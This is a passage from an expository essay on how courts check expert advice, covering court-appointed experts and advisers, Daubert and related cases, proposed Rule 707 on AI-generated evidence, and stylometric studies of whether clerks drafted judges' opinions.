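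The first economist's connection to the case came out only because he recognised it and said so. The lawyers could have provided another check, but the government did not use it. When Pettine told both sides that he intended to hire an adviser, the government's lawyer neither objected nor asked for the economist's name, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Reilly v. U.S.*

A California case concerned a basic skills test for teachers, which candidates from ethnic minorities failed disproportionately often. The trial judge appointed Stephen Klein, a specialist in validating tests, as his technical adviser. The teachers challenging the test objected that Klein had worked closely with the state commission they were suing and with one of its main experts. The judge overruled them, saying they would be able to question Klein fully about his views, but he never called Klein as a witness,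 so they could not.

Before appointing an assessor, an English court must normally give the parties 21 days' notice of the assessor's name, qualifications and the subject they will advise on. The parties have seven days to object. In Germany and France, a party can challenge a court expert for bias on much the same grounds as they could challenge a judge.

### Writing the questions

How a judge words a question largely determines how much of the decision the expert makes. In the warehouse case, suppose the worker had reported that the storage racks were overloaded, and the law protects her if she reasonably believed they were dangerous. The judge could ask an engineer whether the worker's belief was reasonable, which is the question the court has to answer. The judge could instead ask what load the racks could safely carry, and what a worker on the floor would have seen if they were carrying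 more. The engineer knows more than the judge about both, and the judge would still have to decide whether the worker's belief was reasonable.

Rule 706 requires the judge to instruct the expert in writing or at a conference the parties can attend. One judge whom Cecil and Willging interviewed told a computer specialist to interpret the language and explain how the systems worked, but "not to decide the case". Another judge asked an expert in a patent case whether the device infringed the patent, which was the whole dispute.

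Even a narrow question can cause confusion if a technical word also has a legal meaning. In *Pennwalt v. Durand-Wayland*, a 1987 patent case, a court-appointed expert testified that two machines were "functionally equivalent" because they performed some of the same operations. The patent owner argued that this proved infringement under a legal rule called the doctrine of equivalents. The appeals court replied that the expert had given a technical opinion, not applied the legal test.

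The facts an expert assumes matter as much as the question the expert is asked. If the worker says the racks held three tonnes and the employer says one, an engineer who picks a figure has already decided a disputed fact. To prevent this, German procedure requires the judge to tell the expert which version of the disputed facts to assume. French experts must keep to the judge's questions and may not give opinions on the law. Both countries require experts to do the work themselves, though they may use assistants.

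### A science panel for the breast implant lawsuits

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued manufacturers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, was handling the pretrial stage of the federal cases. In 1996 he used Rule 706 to appoint a national science panel made up of an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. A separate committee had suggested candidates, so he did not have to rely on people he knew.

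Pointer asked the panel how far existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused these diseases. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answers. The second question could help a judge who cannot follow the science tell settled points from those on which the panel has taken a side.

Late in 1998 the panel reported that the research did not establish a link between the implants and the diseases. Lawyers for both sides then questioned its members under oath on video, and courts around the country could use the recordings. The work took about two years and cost around $800,000. Pettine, by comparison, had asked to spend up to $1,000 on his economist. The panel's expense was worthwhile mainly because one set of answers could serve thousands of cases.

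The report greatly weakened the claim that implants caused disease, but its effect on the number of lawsuits is harder to judge because several manufacturers had agreed to large settlements before it appeared. Careful selection did not remove every doubt about the panel's neutrality, because one member had financial dealings with the parent company of an implant manufacturer while the panel was working. Pointer refused the plaintiffs' request to exclude that member's evidence. The plaintiffs could at least question him on camera, whereas the California teachers could not question Klein that way.

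### Advice the parties never hear

Klein and Meade could advise in private because neither was a Rule 706 expert. The Federal Judicial Center explains that federal judges can also appoint experts under their inherent power to get the help they need to make decisions. Pettine described a technical adviser as a specialised law clerk. The adviser may translate technical language, set out what the parties disagree about, relate it to the wider science, and even give his own opinion on the disputed facts. The appeals court in *Reilly* upheld the appointment, reasoning that an adviser is not a source of evidence, so the parties have nothing to cross-examine him about.

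The distinction between explaining a dispute and giving an opinion on it is hard to maintain. To turn future wages into a single payment, an economist reduces them by a discount rate, because money paid today can earn interest. A hypothetical claim for $30,000 a year for forty years is worth about $985,000 today at a rate of 1%, and about $693,000 at 3%. An adviser who tells the judge that most economists would prefer the higher rate is explaining the parties' dispute, but he is also giving an opinion that could reduce the award by nearly $300,000, and neither side has had a chance to answer it.

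The First Circuit, the appeals court in *Reilly*, therefore recommended safeguards, which the law firm K&L Gates (2016) summarises. The judge should tell the parties before appointing the adviser, hear any objections and give the adviser a written job description. At the end, the adviser should swear in an affidavit that he kept to it. The affidavit doesn't have to include the advice, so it is little help to a party that suspects the advice was wrong.

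The California teachers lost their case and appealed, partly over Klein's role. The order appointing him had compared him to a law clerk and barred the parties from questioning him. In *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (Graber, 2000), ten of the eleven appeals judges found no abuse of discretion. They acknowledged that the record contained little about the communications between Klein and the trial judge, but without evidence of impropriety they assumed that the judge had done his job properly. The Canadian presumption about copied judgments is similar, except that the losing party in Canada could compare the judgment with the brief, while the teachers had no text to compare.

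The eleventh judge, Wallace Tashima, dissented. He thought trial judges should choose technical advisers openly, deal with claims of bias, define the adviser's duties, forbid advice based on information outside the record, and disclose the advice. He also explained why a technical adviser is not like a law clerk. A judge is an expert in law and can filter out a clerk's bad legal research, but she appoints a technical adviser because she lacks the knowledge to filter out his bad advice.

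US judicial ethics rules were stricter about legal advice than about technical advice, which is riskier because judges are much less able to check it. The federal code of conduct that Cecil and Willging quote allowed a judge to consult a disinterested expert on the law only if the judge told the parties who the expert was and what the advice had been, and gave them a chance to respond. The California trial judge, by contrast, did not have to disclose the substance of Klein's technical advice.

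There is still a reasonable case for private advice. A judge can ask elementary questions without embarrassment, and an expert can tell her plainly that she has misunderstood. One judge who had kept his contacts with an expert formal told Cecil and Willging that he had needed one-to-one teaching, and would not appoint another expert unless he and the expert could talk privately. Private advice is also quicker, because an adviser can answer a question during a break in the trial, while lawyers need time to read and answer a formal report. Another judge had an expert check a draft opinion for technical errors, which can catch mistakes before the opinion is issued.

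Disclosing the advice afterwards preserves most of these benefits. One judge in the study talked to the expert alone but kept a record and told the parties exactly what it contained. Another agreed to report the substance of each conversation. Tashima himself accepted private conversations as long as the court documented the advice. A summary is less reliable than a record, because the judge may leave out a passing remark that changed her mind without her noticing. But even a summary would let a lawyer object if the adviser had used, say, the wrong discount rate. The same considerations apply when the private adviser is an AI system.

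English judges reached a similar position in ship collision cases. Experienced mariners often sit with the judge as assessors, and the parties need permission to call their own experts on seamanship, so the assessors may be the only specialists the judge hears. Judges used to consult them privately. In *The Bow Spring* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that, to be fair, the judge should discuss the questions for the assessors with the parties' lawyers, tell them the answers and hear argument about whether to accept them. The lawyers still cannot cross-examine an assessor, but they can point out, for example, that an answer assumes the wrong speed for one of the ships. The eviction dispute of 2025 showed that it was less clear how far this openness extends outside collision cases.

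### Commenting before the expert has finished

Showing the parties a finished report may not be enough if the report will in practice settle the case. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this in *Mantovanelli v France* (1997). A young woman had died in hospital after a series of operations that began with an infected thumb. Her parents blamed repeated use of an anaesthetic, halothane, and sued the hospital. The French court appointed a medical expert, who interviewed five hospital employees, including the surgeon and the anaesthetist from the last operation. Nobody told the parents when the interviews would take place, and they learned which documents the expert had used only when they received the report. The report was unfavourable to the parents, the French courts refused to order another, and the parents lost their case.

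The European Court held that France had violated the parents' right to a fair hearing, because they could have commented effectively on the expert's report only before he finished it. The expert had answered the same question that the judges had to decide, whether the hospital had been negligent in using halothane, in a field the judges did not know. His report was therefore likely to be the main influence on their view of the facts. The Court found a violation even though the parents had been able to criticise the report in court and French law did not bind the judges to follow it. It did not recognise a general right to attend an expert's interviews or see every document in advance.

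At trial, the parents could argue that the report was mistaken, but they had missed the chance to ask the anaesthetist a follow-up question. The expert had also committed himself to a conclusion, and the judges had no knowledge of their own to help them weigh the parents' criticisms against it.

French civil procedure now requires the expert to consider the parties' comments and to state how he or she dealt with them. Three of the American judges in Cecil and Willging's study instead asked for a preliminary report and let the expert revise it after reading the reports of the parties' experts. Either way, the expert hears the objections before giving final advice, and a reader can see whether they changed it. Early comment matters less when the judge asks about only one part of the problem, because the report is then less likely to settle the whole case.

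### Showing what the judge followed

Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome on the disputed issue was consistent with the appointed expert's advice or testimony. Of the 58 who answered, 51 (88%) said it was, and two said it was not. The other five had either received explanations rather than advice or combined the expert's information with other evidence. In one judge's asbestos cases, juries agreed with the court's expert 13 times out of 16.

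The judges agreed with the experts much more often than the roughly half the time expected if they had ignored the advice and each case had been a simple choice between two sides. This does not prove that the judges simply deferred, because a careful judge and a good expert should often reach the same answer. Twenty-one of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. These are the judges' own recollections, though, and a judge may not know how she would have ruled without the advice.

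One judge said he had doubted the plaintiff's expert until the appointed expert agreed with that testimony. He then ruled that the plaintiff had proved the point. If the appointed expert had been wrong, the ruling would probably have been wrong too. In both cases where the outcome differed from the appointed expert's advice, the judge had relied on a separate legal analysis. This suggests that the judges kept control of the law, while in practice the experts largely decided the technical facts.

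A written record lets readers check this in a particular case. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare* (1996), another breast implant case, a federal judge in Oregon listed the questions he had asked his technical advisers and attached their reports to his opinion, so readers can compare their answers with his conclusions and see where he followed them. In the California case, it is unclear to a reader whether Klein gave the judge an opinion on the teachers' test or only checked the findings for technical mistakes.

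## Judging expert reasoning the judge could not have produced

An expert the judge chose herself may still be wrong, and experts hired by opposing parties usually disagree. In 1858 the US Supreme Court remarked that opposite opinions from professed experts could be had "in any amount", as Haack recalls in *Trials & tribulations* (2003). A short argument suggests that the judge has no good way to choose between them:

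1. The judge hears experts because she lacks the knowledge to answer a question herself.
2. To choose rationally between two experts, or to reject the only one, she must judge whether their reasoning is sound.
3. Judging that takes the knowledge she lacks.

If all three statements are true, she can only guess or let an expert decide for her.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), Scott Brewer argued that courts owe the parties a decision that is not arbitrary, and that judges and jurors without scientific training often cannot provide one. They don't know enough to assess the science themselves. Looking for contradictions may not show which expert is right, because two experts can each be consistent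 and still disagree. Witnesses' behavior is unreliable evidence because lawyers coach them, and credentials often don't help because both experts usually have good ones.

Brewer's remedy was to give one person both the legal authority to decide and the scientific training to understand the evidence. This would remove the first premise, but a judge trained in toxicology would still be a novice in a case about tyres. The parties would also find it hard to respond to the judge's own knowledge if she never stated it.

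In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller distinguished two ways for a court to use an expert. The court can defer to the expert, accepting the conclusion on trust, or the expert can educate the court until it can follow the reasoning. Allen and Miller favoured education because a trial is supposed to end in a decision by the judge or jury. A judge who has learned how a calculation works may catch an error that would otherwise pass into the ruling.

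A judge cannot become an epidemiologist during a trial, but she may not need to. Goldman distinguishes the esoteric statements in an expert's argument, which only specialists can check, from the exoteric ones, which anyone can check. The third premise is therefore too strong, because a judge can often test part of an argument even when she cannot test all of it.

### Five signs a novice can use

Goldman mainly disputes the second premise. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out which of two eyewitnesses was standing closer and which needed glasses. Similarly, a judge may have good grounds for thinking one expert has better reasons than the other, even if she can't assess the reasons themselves. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: credentials, track record, the agreement of other experts, interests and performance in argument.

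Credentials show that people in a field thought someone had mastered its methods. They help a judge rule out a witness with no training, but they help much less in choosing between two professors. They are also only as reliable as the field that grants them. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite their impressive credentials.

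Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice cannot check an expert's answers when the expert gives them, but some become easy to check later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Courts seldom get such confirmation. Nobody may ever learn for certain whether a drug caused a particular child's birth defect, and a witness whom judges have believed in forty trials may only be good at persuading them.

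Agreement among experts is useful to the extent that they reached their views separately. Suppose a chemist endorses 80% of the true claims put to him and 20% of the false ones. His endorsement is four times as likely if a claim is true, so a judge who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. A second chemist's agreement multiplies that ratio of four by

P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

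If the second chemist is equally reliable and works independently, the ratio for his agreement is also four, so the combined ratio is 16 and the judge should be about 94% confident. If he accepts 90% of the first chemist's conclusions whether they are right or wrong, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and his agreement adds nothing. If he checks the first chemist's work and accepts it 95% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the judge's confidence should rise to about 86%.

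Goldman concludes that a novice should not simply count the experts on each side, because a large group may be repeating its leader. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If the judge does not know how reliable a chemist is, the trust of a colleague who is in a good position to assess him is some evidence that he is reliable. Even so, she will learn more by asking how each expert reached the conclusion than by counting how many did.

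An expert's interests are often the easiest sign to discover. Goldman describes a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs, so the gap alone does not show that sponsorship influenced the conclusions.

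Saks (2023) mentions an experiment that provides better evidence. Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, especially on the scale that left more to their own judgment. But both sides usually pay their experts, so a judge who distrusts paid witnesses may have nobody left to believe. People throughout a field can also have an interest in overstating what its methods can do, so even a witness with no stake in the case may repeat the exaggeration.

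Goldman's last sign is how the experts perform in argument. If one answers every objection and the other leaves a serious one unanswered, the first probably knows more. Speed and fluency are much weaker evidence, because an honest expert who stops to think may look worse than a confident one who is wrong. Brewer pointed out that a witness's manner is especially untrustworthy where people will pay for a convincing witness, as they do in adversarial courts.

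These signs help a judge decide whom to trust but do little to reveal a mistake in a particular report. A distinguished engineer with no stake in the case and an excellent record can still misread a delivery note.

### Reasons the judge can test

In the Scottish case *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953), Davie blamed damage to his house on explosives the city had used to build a sewer. The city argued that the court had to accept its expert's evidence because no other expert had contradicted it. Lord President Cooper rejected this argument. He said an expert's job was to give the court the scientific criteria for testing the expert's conclusions, so that the judge or jury could apply those criteria to the facts and form an independent judgment. An unexplained opinion would normally carry little weight, he added, however eminent the scientist.

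The UK Supreme Court went further in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), calling unexplained expert opinions "worthless" and saying that Cooper had understated the point. A home carer had sued after slipping on an icy path while visiting a client. The court allowed her to rely on a health and safety consultant's evidence about the risks and about attachments that improve the grip of shoes. It said a court should ask whether an expert's evidence will help it, whether the expert has the necessary knowledge and is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge supports the evidence.

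In the warehouse case, suppose the employer's engineer writes only that the racks were safe, based on his twenty-five years of experience. The judge can consider his career and who is paying him, but she has no reasoning to examine. The worker's engineer sets out four steps:

1. A plate on the rack gives a limit of 2,000 kg per shelf.
2. The employer's stock records list three pallets of 800 kg on one shelf, or 2,400 kg.
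3. A photograph shows a bent upright. The manufacturer's test table gives a 30% loss of strength for a bent upright, which lowers the limit to 1,400 kg.
4. The shelf was therefore carrying 1,000 kg too much.

The judge doesn't need to know engineering to read the plate and the records or to multiply three by 800. If the employer's lawyer shows that one of the pallets had left the building before the worker complained, the load falls to 1,600 kg. That is within the limit on the plate, so the engineer's conclusion now depends on the bent upright. The judge can also check the test table. If it covers only bends of 10 mm or more, she has found a gap in the argument without knowing how steel behaves, because this bend measures 4 mm.

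She still has to trust the manufacturer's figures. She would probably also not notice if the engineer left out a kind of damage she had never heard of.

A judge who finds such a gap may not be free to act on it. Peter Griffiths fell ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey and sued the tour operator. His expert, a microbiologist, concluded that food or drink at the hotel had probably caused the illness. The company presented no expert evidence and did not cross-examine the microbiologist, but in closing argument its lawyer criticised him for not explaining in his report why he ruled out other causes. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the claim.

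In *Griffiths v TUI* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that this was unfair. A party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence must generally put its criticisms to the witness, even if the witness is an expert. There are exceptions, for example when the report contains an obvious mistake or asserts a conclusion without any reasoning. The microbiologist's report was brief, but it gave enough reasoning that no exception applied.

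The rule protects experts and the parties who rely on them, since the microbiologist might have had a good answer. But it makes the judge depend on the opposing lawyer, much as a district judge depends on the losing party to object to a magistrate judge's report. If the lawyer asks nothing, a judge who finds the reasoning thin may have to accept it. She can guard against this by raising her doubts while the expert can still reply.

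### Departing from the court's own expert

Judges in civil-law countries formally have the same freedom. Under Article 246 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, an expert's findings and conclusions do not bind the judge. German judges also evaluate expert evidence freely, but a judge who departs from a report must give reasons and show where she got the knowledge to disagree. If she finds the report inadequate, she can ask the expert to explain it, or she can order a new report.

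Lawyers who compare legal systems generally say that judges seldom depart from these reports. The German rule helps explain why, because a judge who had the knowledge to contradict the expert might not have needed the report. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar assumption in *Mantovanelli*. The American judges in Cecil and Willging's study also rarely reached a different result from the one their appointed expert advised.

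Counting how often judges send reports back with questions would measure their control better than counting how often they reject reports. A judge who notices that the third step of an expert's report relies on the wrong test table can ask about it without having a rival theory.

### American judges as gatekeepers

In the United States, judges also decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Saks notes that courts have long feared that jurors give experts too much weight. Under a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court admitted scientific testimony only if the method behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. Beecher-Monas (2000) notes in *Intellectual Due Process* that general acceptance was the only question for over seventy years. The test let judges defer to scientists, although judges still had to decide which scientists belonged to the field.

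The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children had been born with serious limb defects, and their parents blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies and found none showing that the drug caused birth defects. The parents' eight experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data.

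The justices read Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence as requiring judges to make sure that expert testimony is reliable as well as relevant. They suggested four questions:

- Can scientists test the theory, and have they done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- How often does the method give wrong answers, and do any standards control its use?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

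No single answer is decisive. Goldman observes that two of the four questions are still about what other experts think. The other two require the judge to examine the method herself, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

The case then went back to the appeals court in California, where Judge Alex Kozinski relied largely on the indirect signs. *Peer Review and Publication* (Haack, 2007) recounts that Kozinski treated publication as a significant indication that research meets minimal scientific standards, though he accepted that it doesn't guarantee reliability. None of the parents' experts had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal, and the parents lost again. It was sensible to use publication as a sign, but peer reviewers don't normally repeat an experiment, so they can miss errors in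 the data.

*Daubert* had told judges to look at an expert's method and leave the conclusion alone. The Supreme Court loosened that restriction in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The mice developed a different kind of cancer, and Joiner was an adult whose exposure had been far smaller. The Court allowed the trial judge to exclude the testimony, explaining that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

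A judge can see many such gaps without scientific training, as with the 4 mm bend in the warehouse. But specialists may have a valid way to bridge a gap she sees. Joiner's experts argued that all the studies together supported their conclusion even if no single one did. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in part, thought that weighing all the evidence together was a legitimate scientific method. A judge who rejects the studies one at a time may never consider what they show together. The Court also told appeals courts to overturn rulings on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same science and both be upheld.

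In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty beyond scientific experts to those who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert looked for four physical signs that the owner had driven on the tyre with too little air. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect. He found traces of all four on this tyre but dismissed each as too slight to count. He also claimed he could tell from the tyre's appearance whether someone had misused it, but he could not say whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000.

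The justices upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the tire expert's conclusion. They required an expert in court to be as rigorous as one working in the field, and let judges choose which of the *Daubert* questions suit the subject. A judge who knows nothing about rubber can still doubt a method that lets the expert discount every sign against his conclusion.

Many judges nevertheless let juries hear expert opinions with too little support, reasoning that the jury could decide how much weight to give them. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that this was one of the problems behind the 2023 amendment of Rule 702. The party offering an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement, including sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case.

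### How well judges apply the tests

Survey evidence suggests that many judges lack the skill to evaluate scientific reasoning themselves. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only 6% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% understood error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which let judges rely on other people's opinions.

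A judge who cannot define a term might still recognise a bad study. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested this by giving 144 Florida judges a description of a harassment case that included an expert's research. Some read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges admitted the flawed studies about as often as the sound one.

In a real case the opposing lawyer might have pointed out the missing control group, so the experiment probably makes judges look worse than they are in practice. But it suggests they would struggle when nobody points out the flaw. Beecher-Monas reached a similar conclusion from judges' opinions. She argued that many judges ignore the science and follow convenient rules with little scientific basis, so they exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless evidence. All of this work is more than twenty years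 old, and the 2023 amendment specifies how convinced judges must be but does not improve their understanding of statistics.

### Proposed Rule 707 and evidence from AI

If an expert witness uses an AI system to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies to the expert. It is less clear what applies if a party offers the system's output through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's standards to the output itself in such cases.

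The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already using such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association said the rule was redundant because existing rules cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

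In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The revised text would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require the party offering the evidence to notify the other side. Furman's report also sets out what a judge should consider, including whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party can access it.

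Sometimes nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result, and the reasons a system prints may not be the ones that produced its answer. The draft note advises judges to exclude unexplained output in most cases. But a party could overcome the problem by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, with validation studies, for example, that it rarely makes mistakes.

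This would let a party offer a track record instead of reasons. Developers can test an AI system on thousands of past cases with known answers, far more than most human experts can offer, but the average error rate may hide a much higher rate in a smaller group. Suppose a system is wrong about 0.5% of the people in 95% of a test sample and 30% of those in the other 5%. Its overall error rate is about 2%, which greatly understates the risk to a defendant in the smaller group. The draft therefore also tells judges to ask whether the developers validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. Even a good answer would only give the judge grounds to defer to the system, without helping the judge understand its reasoning.

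The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether courts need the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, which leaves judges to work with the existing rules for now.

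Ontario has moved further towards adopting a rule. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers had sent draft rules to the province's attorney general and expected revised text in November. A court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data and its inputs, and to provide evidence that it is reliable. Parties would not automatically have to disclose their prompts, which may reveal legal strategy, but a judge could refuse to admit the output if they kept the prompts secret.

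Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity, or her *lack* of productivity, with that of her colleagues. The two prompts would produce materially different answers. A judge who could not explain how the system works could still see that the second question was loaded.

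## Finding out who wrote the reasons

Courts make it hard for a losing party who suspects that someone else did the judge's reasoning to find out who wrote the opinion. In the United States, clerks' duty of confidentiality and the 1941 *Morgan* decision generally prevent a party from questioning the clerk or the judge. Judges and arbitrators who sit in panels deliberate in secret. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume that officials did their jobs properly until a party shows otherwise, usually without being able to see the drafts.

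A few US Supreme Court justices have left their drafts in public archives. *Judicial Ghostwriting* (Rosenthal and Yoon, 2011) describes an earlier study that compared the drafts of Thurgood Marshall and Lewis Powell. Marshall's clerks were easier to identify by their writing than Powell's, apparently because Powell had several people edit each draft. For most judges, though, researchers have only the published opinions.

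### Counting common words

Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing style, often used to infer an author from the text alone. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace applied it to the unsigned *Federalist Papers* and concluded that James Madison, not Alexander Hamilton, probably wrote them. They counted function words such as "the", "also" and "with", because writers tend to use these at the same rate whatever the subject, while a word like "stallion" may reflect only what the case is about.

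Rosenthal and Yoon applied the idea to Supreme Court majority opinions. They expected a justice who wrote alone to have a more consistent style than one who relied on clerks, since most clerks leave after a year. They measured each justice's consistency in four steps:

1. Count how often each of 63 function words appears in each opinion.
2. Calculate how often it would appear if the justice always used it at the same rate. If "the" makes up 6% of all the justice's words, a 4,000-word opinion should contain 240.
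3. Square the difference between the actual and expected counts, and divide by the expected count. An opinion with 280 uses of "the" scores 40² ÷ 240, or 6.7. One with 245 scores 0.1.
4. Add up these scores for every word in every opinion, and divide by the total that chance alone would produce.

In symbols, the variability score is

*V* = Σ (*c* − *e*)² ÷ *e*, divided by 63(*K* − 1)

where *c* is an actual count, *e* is the expected count and *K* is the number of opinions. The sum also includes one category for all the other words. A justice whose rates never changed would score about 1.

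Every justice scored well above 1. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote his opinions in longhand and gave his clerks mostly minor tasks, had the lowest score, 1.78. Sandra Day O'Connor had one of the highest, 3.85. Scores were fairly stable from 1900 to 1950 and then rose steadily while clerks took on more of the drafting. As a check, the researchers scored Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, the two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions. Posner scored 2.60 and Easterbrook 2.42, both lower than any justice then on the Court.

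Other scores fit less well. William Rehnquist said that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all his cases, yet he scored 3.01. John Paul Stevens, who had a reputation for drafting his own opinions, scored 3.30. Rosenthal and Yoon call their evidence circumstantial. Some justices may naturally vary their style more than others, and some clerks are good mimics. One of William Brennan's clerks recalled that Brennan let him and his fellow clerk, Richard Posner, draft opinions because they could imitate Brennan.

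The length of the opinions is a more serious problem. Suppose "the" makes up 7% of an opinion's words instead of the justice's usual 6%. A 2,000-word opinion would then have 140 uses instead of 120, for a score of 3.3, while a 4,000-word opinion would have 280 instead of 240, for a score of 6.7. The same change in style counts twice as much in an opinion twice as long. Rosenthal and Yoon chose a measure that does not depend on length if a writer's rates are constant, but none of the justices had constant rates.

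O'Connor's opinions averaged 4,878 words, Posner's 2,714 and Easterbrook's 2,400. If we subtract from each score the 1 that chance would produce, then divide by average length in thousands of words, O'Connor's score becomes 0.58 and Posner's and Easterbrook's both become 0.59. This adjustment is crude, but it removes the difference between O'Connor and the two judges. The researchers were puzzled that the three justices whose dissents they examined had lower scores in dissent. Length could explain this too, because dissents are usually shorter. It may also explain much of the rise in scores after 1950, since opinions nearly doubled in length. Clerks may well be the reason opinions grew longer, but the scores add little evidence of that.

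### Choosing between two possible authors

A researcher with writing samples from two people can test which person's writing a disputed text more closely resembles. Rosenthal and Yoon did this for pairs of justices. They labelled one justice's opinions −1 and the other's +1, then used linear regression to find the function-word weights that best separated the two groups. To classify an opinion, they multiplied the frequency of each function word by its weight and added the results. They assigned the opinion to the first justice if the total was negative and to the second if it was positive. They tested each opinion with weights calculated from all the others, so that its own label could not affect the result.

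The method assigned 94% of Stephen Breyer's opinions correctly when the alternative was Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and 96% of hers. It correctly assigned only 40% of Clarence Thomas's opinions when the alternative was O'Connor, which is worse than guessing, since that would have got about half of them right.

These tests were easier than identifying a clerk's work. The researchers had hundreds of signed opinions to learn from, while a losing party rarely has any opinions that a particular clerk is known to have drafted. The method must also pick one of the two candidates, even if somebody else wrote the text. And if clerks drafted many of the opinions a justice signed, the method has learned to recognise the output of the justice's chambers rather than the justice's own writing.

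### A judge who identified his clerks' drafts

Easterbrook made a better test possible. He wrote his opinions himself, except that he let each clerk draft one, usually near the end of the clerk's year. For *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (2012), Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon guessed which opinions the clerks had drafted, and Easterbrook agreed to tell them the answers afterwards.

The researchers began with a simpler problem. They took 1,630 opinions issued under Easterbrook's name, added 26 by other judges on his court, one for each year, and tried to pick out the added ones. One test looked for opinions with an unusually large number of words that were rare in the whole collection. It flagged 8 of the 26 added opinions (31%) and 63 of Easterbrook's (4%). Because there were so many more Easterbrook opinions, even a 4% error rate meant that 63 of the 71 flagged opinions (89%)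 were false alarms.

They then combined this test with measures of function words, punctuation and the hundred most common words, and ranked each year's opinions from most to least suspicious. The impostor came first in 8 of the 26 years. On average, impostors ranked 26% of the way down the list, while random guessing would put them about halfway.

The clerks' drafts were much harder to find. On average they ranked 45% of the way down, only slightly better than guessing. In case the method had learned to spot other judges rather than clerks, the researchers retrained it on the clerks' drafts from half of the years and tested it on the rest. The average ranking improved from 45% to 40%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

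Bodwin and colleagues conclude that the clerks had learned to write almost exactly like Easterbrook, with help from his editing. Clerks should be easier to detect if they start drafting in their first month and their judge barely edits. The study covers only one judge, but it shows that a method can tell judges apart fairly well and still be nearly useless for finding a clerk's draft.

### Clerks who sign their names

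Dutch judgments name the clerk as well as the judge, which removes some of the guesswork about who wrote them. Mascini and Holvast (2023), in *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments That...*, used this to test Posner's complaint that inexperienced clerks hide their uncertainty behind long, formulaic opinions full of citations. If Posner was right, experienced clerks should write shorter, less standardised judgments with fewer references.

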